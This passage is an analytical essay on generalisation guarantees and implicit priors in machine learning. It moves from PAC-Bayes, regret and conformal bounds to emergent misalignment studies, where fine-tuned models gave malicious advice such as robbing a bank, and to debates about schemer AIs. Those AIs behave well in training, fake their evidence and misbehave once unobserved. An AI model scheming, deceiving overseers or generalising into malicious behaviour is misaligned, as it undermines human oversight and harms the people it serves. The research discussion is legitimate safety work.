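Misspecification can also lead to bad predictions when the inputs don't shift. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen used a model that could represent the true formula for the average output but assumed equally noisy outputs everywhere. About half the examples in their simulated data had no noise. The posterior gave too much weight to needlessly complicated formulas and predicted badly. They propose using a generalised posterior and choosing its learning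 rate η by testing how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict each next example. This makes the posterior wider, whereas the cold posteriors that helped some networks are narrower, so knowing that a model is misspecified doesn't tell a user whether to widen or narrow the posterior.

Another remedy is to stop the weights from concentrating on one hypothesis. Thomas Minka pointed out in 2000 that Bayesian averaging assumes exactly one model is true, so it is not a way of combining models. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only hypotheses are 40% and 90%. After 1,000 tosses, nearly all the posterior probability will almost certainly be on 40%, the closer of the two. Fixed weights of 0.6 on the 40% hypothesis and 0.4 on the 90% hypothesis would give a forecast of exactly 60%. An ensemble gives its members fixed, equal weights however much data there is, which may be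 another reason ensembles do well when no single network is right.

When the new inputs are known in advance, Hidetoshi Shimodaira's method from 2000 addresses the shift by weighting each training example's log-likelihood by the frequency of its input in the new data relative to the training data. The fit then favours the hypothesis that is best where the model will be used. In the straight-line example, someone who expected inputs mostly between 0.8 and 1 would get a line that has a slope of about 1.8 and is close to the curve in that range. No weights would help someone who expected inputs near 3, because there are no training examples there.

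## Guarantees that need no true prior

Where there are no training data, a Bayesian's forecasts are only as good as the prior. Some guarantees don't need a true prior and rely instead on an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, or on feedback after every prediction.

The simplest guarantee comes from held-out examples. Suppose someone tests a finished classifier on n examples that played no part in its training, and that these examples and all future ones are independent draws from one source. With probability at least 1 − ε, the true error rate exceeds the test error rate by at most

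√(ln(1/ε) / (2n))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 test examples and a 5% chance of failure, this is 0.012.

The formula doesn't apply to errors on the training examples, because training chose the classifier for making few errors on them. If training chooses from M classifiers, any of them might have done well by luck, so ln(M/ε) has to replace ln(1/ε). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calculates that the gap is then at most 0.062 for 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples. His next example is a network with 100 hidden units that classifies pictures of 10,000 pixels, where every weight is −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, and with 10,000 training examples the adjusted formula limits the gap to about 5.9. (Alquier gives 13.58, apparently a slip.) Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is true but useless, and researchers call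 such bounds vacuous.

### Margin bounds

Counting classifiers doesn't work for a support vector machine, because there are infinitely many hyperplanes, but the margin can take the place of the count. Suppose that every input's list of features has length at most R, the boundary passes through the origin, and someone fixes a margin γ in advance. By a standard result, with probability at least 1 − ε, the error rate of every such boundary is at most

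(share of training examples on the wrong side or within γ of the boundary) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/ε) / (2n))

With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the last two terms add up to 0.21. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it also works for kernels with infinitely many. It gives a reason to prefer wide margins without requiring any belief about which functions are likely. Like the held-out test, it assumes new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

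### PAC-Bayes bounds

The formula for M classifiers gives each of them an equal share, ε/M, of the permitted chance of failure. The shares need not be equal. If classifier h gets a share επ(h), where the numbers π(h) add up to one, then with probability at least 1 − ε every classifier satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/ε)) / (2n))

where R(h) is its true error rate and r(h) its error rate on the training examples. Researchers call π a prior, but here it only divides up an allowance for bad luck. Nobody has to believe it. A poor choice of π makes the bound loose, not false.

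The user has to fix π before seeing the data. Otherwise she could give the whole allowance to whichever classifier fit best and treat its training error as a test error.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinitely many classifiers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The user picks a classifier at random from a distribution ρ, which may depend on the data in any way. Researchers call ρ a posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), which measures how far ρ has moved from π, replaces ln(1/π(h)). One version, for error rates, is

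average R under ρ ≤ average r under ρ + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/ε)) / (2n))

With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500 and a 5% chance of failure, ln(2√n/ε) is 8.3 and the gap is at most √(508.3/20,000), or about 0.16. David McAllester's original bound also gives 0.16. If the average training error is 5%, the average true error is at most 21%, with 95% confidence. The formula simplifies a bound by Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer that is tighter, especially when training errors are rare. With no training errors in this example, their bound limits the average true error to 5%.

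When π and ρ are Gaussians with variance 1, centred on 0 and w respectively, the divergence between them is ½‖w‖². SVM training penalizes the same quantity, which we earlier interpreted as a negative log prior. Here it measures how far the weights have moved from a point chosen in advance, and we don't need to believe that the true weights are near that point.

Minimising bounds of this kind also resembles Bayesian updating. Alquier shows that in a related bound by Olivier Catoni, the best choice of ρ is proportional to π(h) exp(−λ r(h)), where λ is a constant that the user fixes beforehand. This ρ is a generalised posterior, like those used for Bayesian SVMs, and it minimises the bound even if π describes nobody's beliefs.

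### Bounds for large networks

For years, PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks were vacuous, meaning too loose to be informative. According to Alquier, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first useful ones in 2017, for networks that classify handwritten digits. They centred a Gaussian prior on the random starting weights instead of zero, and trained the posterior to minimise the bound itself. Their bounds on the error rate were between 0.16 and 0.22, while the actual rate was about 0.03.

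Recent work on language models uses a prior that, like Solomonoff's, gives less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions. Each hypothesis is a small update to a model that someone else has already trained. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. LoRA, a common method, produces updates that take at least 800,000 bits to describe. With 800,000 bits and the paper's largest dataset, which has about 300,000 examples, the formula above would allow a gap of 0.96. The paper's own method shares a few numbers across each layer and rounds them heavily. In one version for a model with eight billion weights, the whole update takes 80 bits, and the formula would allow a gap of about 0.21 even with only 792 examples.

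On the largest dataset, their bounds on the error rates of five judges ranged from 0.169 to 0.226. The compressed judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those trained with LoRA. Even the lowest bound allows one wrong verdict in six, and it doesn't show which kinds of answer the judge gets wrong.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study a model with four billion weights that learns from rewards for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They first train a large update to the model, then train a tiny one to imitate it. Only the tiny update counts towards the bound, so the large one can be as large as needed to find good behaviour. In four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy.

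How tight a bound is depends heavily on the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers searching for a good prompt instead of changing a model's weights, and explains that a prior that treats all prompts alike can give a vacuous bound because there are so many of them. Suppose prompts are 20 words long and the vocabulary has 100,000 words. Under a uniform prior, each prompt contributes 230 to the formula, and with 100 examples the gap is 1.09. A prior that favours ordinary English might reduce that contribution to 60 and the gap to 0.57.

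A held-out test is usually better for someone who only wants a number, and as few as 1,000 examples give a gap of 0.04. Lamb and colleagues argue that labelled safety data may be too scarce to set aside, and that their bounds also show which properties of an update help it generalise. But the bounds require the original model to be independent of the examples, which is hard to verify when the examples come from public datasets that the model's developers may have used.

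All these bounds also require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. Lamb and colleagues note that a judge's guarantee no longer holds if the model being judged, its settings or the mix of prompts changes. Zhu and colleagues say their bounds fail when the subject changes, unless someone has labelled examples from the new subject.

### Regret bounds

Online learning does not assume that the data come from a common source. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt gives the example of someone who bets on horse races after seeing what a billion other people recommend. With an online learning method, the bettor is guaranteed to do almost as well overall as the best of these advisers, even if the results follow no pattern or an opponent picks them.

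Suppose each adviser's loss in a race is between 0 and 1. The bettor gives every adviser a weight of exp(−ηL), where L is the adviser's total loss so far and η is a constant, and divides his stake in proportion to the weights. The weights of N advisers start with a total of N. Each race in which the bettor loses ℓ multiplies this total by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T races, the total can't be less than the best adviser's own weight. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

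bettor's total loss − best adviser's total loss ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The difference on the left is the bettor's regret. With the best choice of η, the limit on the right is

√(T ln N / 2)

For a billion advisers and 1,000 races, this is 102, or about 0.10 per race. After 100,000 races, it would be about 0.01 per race. The number of advisers has little effect because only its logarithm appears in the formula.

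Steinhardt points out that Bayes' rule is itself an algorithm of this kind under log loss. The probability that a Bayesian gives to the data D is the sum of P(h) × P(D | h) over all hypotheses h, so it is at least as large as any single term. Her total log loss therefore exceeds that of any h by at most ln(1/P(h)), whatever the data, even if none of the hypotheses is true. With a billion equally probable hypotheses, this bound is 20.7, however many predictions she makes.

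This partly answers a question that Steinhardt raises. He says that Bayesians assume the data came from the prior, which is rarely true, so their methods must succeed because of some other, unstated assumption. For log loss, it is enough that some hypothesis predicts well and has a reasonable prior probability. Steinhardt makes a similar assumption for his own methods, that at least one model in the set is good.

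A regret bound has three limits. If all the advisers are bad, the bettor may do badly too. He also has to find out every adviser's loss after each race. And the bound compares him with the advisers on the races that actually happened, which is fair when bets don't affect the horses. When a learner's actions change what happens next, the best adviser's score on the actual record may differ from the score the learner would have got by following that adviser from the start.

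### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any trained model, including an SVM or a neural network. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and someone has 99 sales that the model didn't train on. She measures the model's error on each sale, ignoring its sign, and finds that the 90th smallest is £30,000. For a new house, she predicts that the price will be within £30,000 of the model's estimate. If the 99 sales and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the smallest 90, and so no more than £30,000, is therefore at least 90%.

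De Finetti's theorem also assumes exchangeability and would supply a prior for an infinite sequence of sales, but the user doesn't need to know it. The guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, though the ranges will then be wide. However, the 90% is an average over all houses, so if one house in ten is a farm, the ranges could miss the price of every farm and still meet the guarantee.

*KMM-CP* (2026) describes exchangeability as rarely realistic in practice. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a weighted version in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each recorded error gets a weight proportional to

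w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among old inputs

Suppose farms make up 20% of the old sales and will make up half of the new ones. A farm then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and any other house gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The user finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new house's own weight as an infinite error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this restores the guarantee if she knows the ratio. In practice she usually has to estimate it from a sample of new inputs.

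Weighting also makes the ranges less reliable. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) compares this to having a smaller sample. By a common rule of thumb, 100 old sales with these weights are equivalent to only 64 unweighted ones. Some theoretical bounds reduce the sample size more. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one kind of input becomes 21 times as common, and these bounds are calculated as if the whole sample were 21 times smaller.

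The old and new inputs also have to overlap. If the old sales included no farms, the ratio for farms would be infinite and no weighting could help. When there is little overlap, the method fails in a sensible way, by widening the predicted range. If the 99 old sales have a total weight of 99 and the new house has a weight above 11, the new house has more than 10% of the total weight, so the range includes every possible price. The range widens like this only if the user knows that the house is unusual.

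### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s may seem to conflict with the guarantees so far. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Bowls of the same kind are either all tasty or all not tasty. Suppose a learner has seen whether six of the kinds are tasty and must predict the other two. There are four possible combinations of answers for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last. If all four combinations count equally, every learner has an average error rate of one half on the two unseen kinds.

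For two classes and finitely many possible inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs outside its training set, averaged uniformly over all possible labelings of those inputs. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". By his argument, choosing the method that does best in cross-validation has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst.

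Wolpert's critics objected to the uniform average, which amounts to a prior under which each unseen label is an independent toss of a fair coin. Observations cannot help predict such labels, so all learners do equally badly. Wolpert replied that other averages could favour either of two algorithms, and that anyone who prefers one must show that the world suits it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two lists, each with an entry for every possible target function. Roughly, an algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the functions that actually occur.

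Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he is the one who needs the uniform average. They accept a weaker claim that doesn't use this average, which is that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. But most standard methods also take a model as input, such as a kernel, a set of advisers or a prior, and can be justified relative to that model. Cross-validation is better than its opposite in this sense, because it provably chooses nearly the best of the candidates it is given.

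This position seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict PAC-Bayes bounds.

If the labels were coin tosses, a classifier with a short description would get about half of the training examples wrong, and one that fitted them all would need such a long description that its bound would be vacuous. Both bounds would still be true. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the gap between the error rates on training examples and new ones, but whether the training error is low depends on the data.

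### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky's challenge was about an AI that makes people happy only until it can fill the universe with smiling faces. None of the guarantees above covers a case where the first failure happens on inputs unlike the training data and is unrecoverable.

Suppose the AI has made 10,000 decisions without a failure. If future decisions came from the same source, its failure rate would be below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, which still allows almost 300 failures in a million decisions. But an AI that misbehaves only once it can get away with it will have a perfect record until then, however long the record is. Weighted conformal prediction doesn't help, because it needs the old cases to overlap with the new ones, and the old cases include none in which the AI could deceive anyone.

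A regret bound holds for any sequence of events, including this one, but it limits total loss, measured on a scale where the worst possible loss in a round is 1. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, a regret of 102 on that scale is equivalent to 102 million ordinary mistakes. The bound also assumes accurate feedback, but this AI fakes its evidence.

As a rough solution, Steinhardt suggested adding an action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The AI would ask whenever it was more than trivially uncertain. He admitted that this left open how to bound the regret of the other actions. He also doubted that the problem would arise, because an AI intelligent enough to function at a human level would cope with changes of context. Another participant answered that humans often cope badly with such changes. In any case, Yudkowsky's AI understands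 its new situation perfectly well, but the action that best serves its goal is now a terrible one.

Suppose one of a billion hypotheses about what people want is right, and programmers always answer an AI's questions truthfully. An AI that follows the majority of the hypotheses not yet refuted makes at most 29 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining, but any of these mistakes could be fatal. An AI that acts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks, never makes a mistake. But each question may eliminate only one hypothesis, so it might have to ask 999,999,999 times. Both guarantees require the right hypothesis to be among the billion.

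A Bayesian can make a different kind of claim, before any failure has happened and without assuming that new cases resemble old ones. Suppose the smiling faces are worth 1 if people want smiles and −1,000 if they want to be happy, and asking loses 0.001. If q is her probability that people want to be happy, acting without asking loses an extra 1,000q on average, so she should ask whenever q is above one in a million. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, someone whose prior truly reflects her beliefs must also believe that her procedure is justified.

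She can't claim that q is right, because her prior set it and the past cases don't change it. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, if "people want to be happy" takes 20 more bits to describe than "people want smiles", q is just under one in a million and she doesn't ask. Steinhardt similarly argued that for any program that fits everything so far, a slightly longer one fits equally well and then assigns a huge penalty to the next action. He said that being Bayesian only gives the longer program a low prior probability, which doesn't remove the problem.

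## Which behaviour training favours where the data do not decide

Training favours some programs over others, even among those that fit the data well. Where the data are consistent with several behaviours, this bias determines which one the trained model shows. It is easy to imagine a program that fits all the training data and then does something terrible, but whether training produces one depends on this bias. This is the strongest reason to care about a learner's implicit prior.

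### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out examples from the training source. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations.

Suppose a checkout camera scores each fruit as c × (colour clue) + s × (shape clue). The two clues always agree in the training pictures, and the right score is 1 when both clues are 1, so any weights with c + s = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A camera whose weights start at c = 0.3 and s = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while one that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both give the same scores on held-out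 pictures from the training shops, where the clues also agree. If another shop's coloured lamps reduce the colour clue to 0 and leave the shape clue at 1, the first camera gives a score of 0.3 and the second gives 0.8.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and confirmed that held-out performance was the same. They then ran stress tests, such as corrupting the inputs or scoring different groups of people separately. In every application, models that had looked equivalent performed differently on some of these tests. This variation matters more than the average drop in performance, because a fault that the training data made unavoidable would have appeared in every model.

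The training data force some faults. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Suppose the ink predicts the diagnosis 95% of the time and the lesion's appearance predicts it 90% of the time. After 100 typical examples, the likelihood favours "go by the ink" by about 300,000 to one, and more examples would soon outweigh any sensible prior against that rule. The remedy is different data, such as pictures without ink. An implicit prior decides the outcome only when the competing rules fit the data about equally well.

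Geirhos and colleagues called the tendency to learn such unintended rules "shortcut learning". The best-known example in an agent, which Langosco and colleagues described in 2023, comes from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem.

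Bayes' rule suggests why so few episodes can be enough. If a prior favours "run right" over "get the coin" by a billion to one, and each episode with a moved coin is half as probable under "run right" as under "get the coin", then 30 such episodes bring the odds to about even. A run of 1,500 episodes would contain about 30 of them. The commenter adds that astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the mixture of episodes, and training did not end at any of them.

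### Bad code and bad advice

The CoinRun agent kept its skill but applied it to the wrong target. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in language models, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned finished models, or trained them a little further, on 6,000 requests for code answered with code containing security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

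The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. An answer counts as misaligned if a language model rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the two control groups, neither of which showed the effect. One group was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material.

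Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank. Correct advice had no such effect. Wrong advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so fine-tuning was not just undoing that training.

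Other groups have found high rates of misalignment in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate from 0 to 40.7%.

Bayes' rule offers a possible explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account. Suppose a model treats its training text as evidence about who wrote it. Before fine-tuning, it assigns a probability of 98% to a careful author, 1% to one who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, and 1% to one who is malicious in everything. Thousands of insecure programs rule out the careful author. The other two would be equally likely to write them, so each rises from 1% to 50%, although the programs give no evidence about how the author behaves on other topics. The account also fits the control with teaching material, because a careful author would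 also write insecure examples for teaching.

On the rival view, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, gradient descent changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, without anything resembling inference, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour.

Nadaf tested the two accounts on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model process the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The directions in which its internal activity differed were similar across four unrelated topics. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the misaligned rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activity made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on a fixed amount of bad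 advice also made the model more misaligned when the advice covered four topics rather than one. The inference account predicts this, because an author who gives bad advice on four topics is unlikely to be decent on the rest.

Other results in the same paper fit the inference account less well. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it did not separate the broad change from the narrow one. In Nadaf's own training runs on code, models trained on teaching material gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on plain insecure code, whereas the inference account predicts a lower rate for the teaching material. All of these results come from a single model.

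### Whether the broad change is easier

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that training more easily reaches a solution that is broadly misaligned than one that gives bad advice on only one topic. They support this by measuring how efficient and stable each solution is, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

A model with two weights shows how training can favour a broad change over a narrow one. Let s be the weight on a feature of strength 3 that all questions share, and t the weight on a feature of strength 1 found only in medical questions. Suppose fine-tuning has to change the answers to medical questions by 1, so 3s + t = 1. The answers to other questions then change by 3s. The narrow solution, which leaves those answers unchanged, is s = 0 and t = 1. Gradient descent from zero moves s three times as fast as t and stops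 at s = 0.3 and t = 0.1, so the answers to other questions change by 0.9. This solution has a squared length of 0.10, compared with 1 for the narrow one, so a ridge penalty or a Gaussian prior would favour it too. If the shared feature had a strength of one third instead of 3, the answers to other questions would change by only 0.1.

In this example, the preference for breadth comes from how strongly the model represents the shared feature before fine-tuning. A language model's representations come mostly from pretraining, its first and longest phase of training. The relevant prior is therefore the state of the pretrained model, not the distribution of its random starting weights. This state is fixed before the fine-tuning data are used, as a prior should be.

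Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and varying how the step size rose and fell during training. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with meaningfully better answers to general questions. This fits the claim that the broad solution is the easy one, but changing the step size is a mild intervention, and there may be a narrow solution that these runs did not reach.

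The pretraining data may matter less than one would guess. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained four models from scratch on data in which the misaligned version of each task made up between 32.5% and 100% of the total. All four then learned the aligned version and were given eight steps of misaligned training on one task in one domain. For an easy task, the pretraining share had little effect on how far the misalignment spread. For a harder task, the spread seemed to depend on whether pretraining had included the misaligned version.

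In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training examples to similar prompts, rather than fine-tuning switching on a general evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the worse the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the two-weight model, too, outputs change most for prompts that share strong features with the training examples.

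In their other experiments, details of the data made a large difference. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. In the open model Olmo, different harmful datasets did not all move the model in one common direction, contrary to one claim. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

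The evidence against the evil-character explanation is weaker. Li and colleagues told four unmodified models to act evil, and on average the badness of their answers did not depend on distance from the training prompts. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation between badness and distance was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning, so distance does not distinguish the instruction's effect from that of fine-tuning in that model.

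Some findings may be artefacts of the data or the scoring. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that just 40 examples of safe financial advice reversed the misalignment and that further bad advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds. It calls it an open question why the misalignment is so broad.

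### Christiano's proposal to learn a better prior

Someone who distrusts a network's implicit prior could try to replace it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in *Better priors as a safety problem*, an essay that *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines. He thinks that fitting a neural network to data amounts to using the wrong prior. People bring logic, an idea of cause and effect, and an expectation that the world follows laws to the data. A network has to learn all this from the data, and until it does, it may generalise in ways that people would not endorse.

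The theory of universal priors, such as Solomonoff's, suggests that this should not matter in the end. A prior P is universal if, for every other computable prior Q, there is a constant c > 0 such that

P(x) > c Q(x)

for all data x. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a learner using P loses at most 100 bits more than one using Q, however long the data. But 100 bits can matter a great deal when data are few, and like a regret bound, this limit on total loss doesn't protect a single important prediction.

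Christiano's more unusual worry is that a learner with a poor prior may find a better one indirectly. Suppose that describing the laws behind some data takes 100 bits under the learner's own prior. Describing a reasoning agent with a good prior takes 40 bits, and that agent needs another 30 to identify the laws. The indirect route takes 70 bits, so the learner's prior favours it by 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. The learner's predictions for new cases then depend on the agent, which may predict accurately only while that serves its own aims. Christiano thinks it is unclear how serious this is in practice. Belrose and Pope object that the idea comes from Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out, and that neural networks look nothing like it. Christiano believes the argument carries over from programs to networks, but this is its least supported step.

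His proposal is to let people supply the prior. Let Z be a text of background assumptions, such as "lighting changes a fruit's colour but not its shape". People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how probable each label would be if Z were true. Neither task requires reading the whole dataset. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, and a search then looks for the Z that maximises

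log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Finally, people who have read the winning text predict labels for a sample of the new cases, and another network learns to imitate them. People use the assumptions to apply what was learned from the old cases to the new ones, so no network has to do this itself. In the camera example, people would learn from the text to go by shape under coloured lamps.

The search for the text Z maximises the log prior plus the log likelihood, so it returns a MAP estimate and discards any other text that fits the data equally well. Z also has to be fairly short for a person to judge it. For tasks beyond human ability, Christiano would need other AI systems to help people evaluate longer texts, and those systems could have aims of their own. *Notes on Learning the Prior* is strongly critical in places but tries to balance scepticism with optimism.

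### Counting schemers

The agent in Christiano's argument predicts well for reasons of its own. An AI like this, which behaves well in training as a means to other ends, is called a schemer. In a passage Belrose and Pope quote from the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith, another AI safety researcher, discusses why training might produce one. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to earn high reward for now. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

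Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves "substantive weight" unless something about training rules it out. He concedes that this reasoning is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible sums. Almost all functions that fit those examples get nearly every other problem wrong, because a function picked at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each new problem. By the same reasoning, networks should memorise their examples and learn nothing else, yet they learn to add. The parody uses the same uniform average over functions as the no-free-lunch theorem.

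Networks generalise even though bad solutions are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found networks with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary SGD found, which got 98.5% right. Belrose and Pope conclude that a kind of solution is not more likely just because there are more solutions of that kind. They also doubt that a network has a separate "goal slot" whose possible contents could be counted. In their view, a goal is a summary of behaviour, so an argument that fails for behaviours also fails for goals. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

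The parody refutes the uniform count, but it does not show that training avoids schemers. A network that has memorised its examples fails on new ones, so held-out tests show that training rarely produces such networks. A schemer passes held-out tests drawn from the same source as the training data, as a commenter under the essay notes, because answering correctly serves its purpose. Success at addition is therefore only indirect evidence about whether training produces schemers.

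Several replies accept that counting functions is a mistake and propose counting something else. One commenter observes that simpler functions are produced by more settings of the weights, so counting settings leads to the correct prediction that networks will learn to add. Another argues that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, because a short description leaves the remaining bits free to take any value.

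Suppose an AI's description includes a 20-bit field for its goal, and only one setting means "be helpful". A schemer could have any of the other million or so settings, but its description also needs b extra bits for planning and deception. Each schemer is then 2ᵇ times less probable than the helpful AI, and together the schemers outweigh it by about

2²⁰⁻ᵇ to 1

For the same number of goals, raising b from 10 to 30 changes the odds from a thousand to one in favour of schemers to a thousand to one against them, a factor of a million.

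The commenter thinks b should be small for a powerful AI, because such a system must already be able to plan and deceive. He grants that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of the truth and its story, and that a prior penalising slow programs would make deception less likely. Belrose and Pope think training is biased against schemers for other reasons. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can misbehave without being caught. Nobody has measured b or anything equivalent to it.

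Even in tiny networks, the probability of a function depends heavily on the measure used. In the earlier example of a single unit with two inputs, gradient descent learned "always 1" with probability 0.40. Weighting functions by their volume in weight space gives 0.54, while weighting them equally gives 0.125, because eight functions fit the one training example. The evidence that SGD roughly follows volume in larger networks comes from small tasks with known answers, and does not show how much volume schemers occupy.

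Another participant answers that the exact measure hardly matters, because under every reasonable one most goals differ from what people want. The reply is that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained models rarely generalise as intended. Language models follow instructions in many languages after instruction training in English alone, and image classifiers work on new photographs, so whatever measure training follows must favour the intended behaviour fairly often. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form of such arguments as concluding that the more numerous outcome is likelier "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. The bias of training can supply such a reason for neural networks, but the two sides disagree about whether it makes schemers more or less likely.

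### What anyone has predicted

Someone who knew the implicit prior could calculate, before training, the probability of each behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The calculation is easy for the camera with two clues. If both weights start as independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score under coloured lamps has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The kernels of infinitely wide networks allow similar calculations.

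For language models, there is little evidence that this behaviour can be predicted in advance. According to Li and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. People made predictions only after they knew the effect existed, and these mostly concern how strongly it will appear on different prompts. Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer of each network that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. When they added random tokens to the end of a prompt, the answers changed a lot, but distance explained almost none of the change. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but finding it requires fine-tuning the model first.

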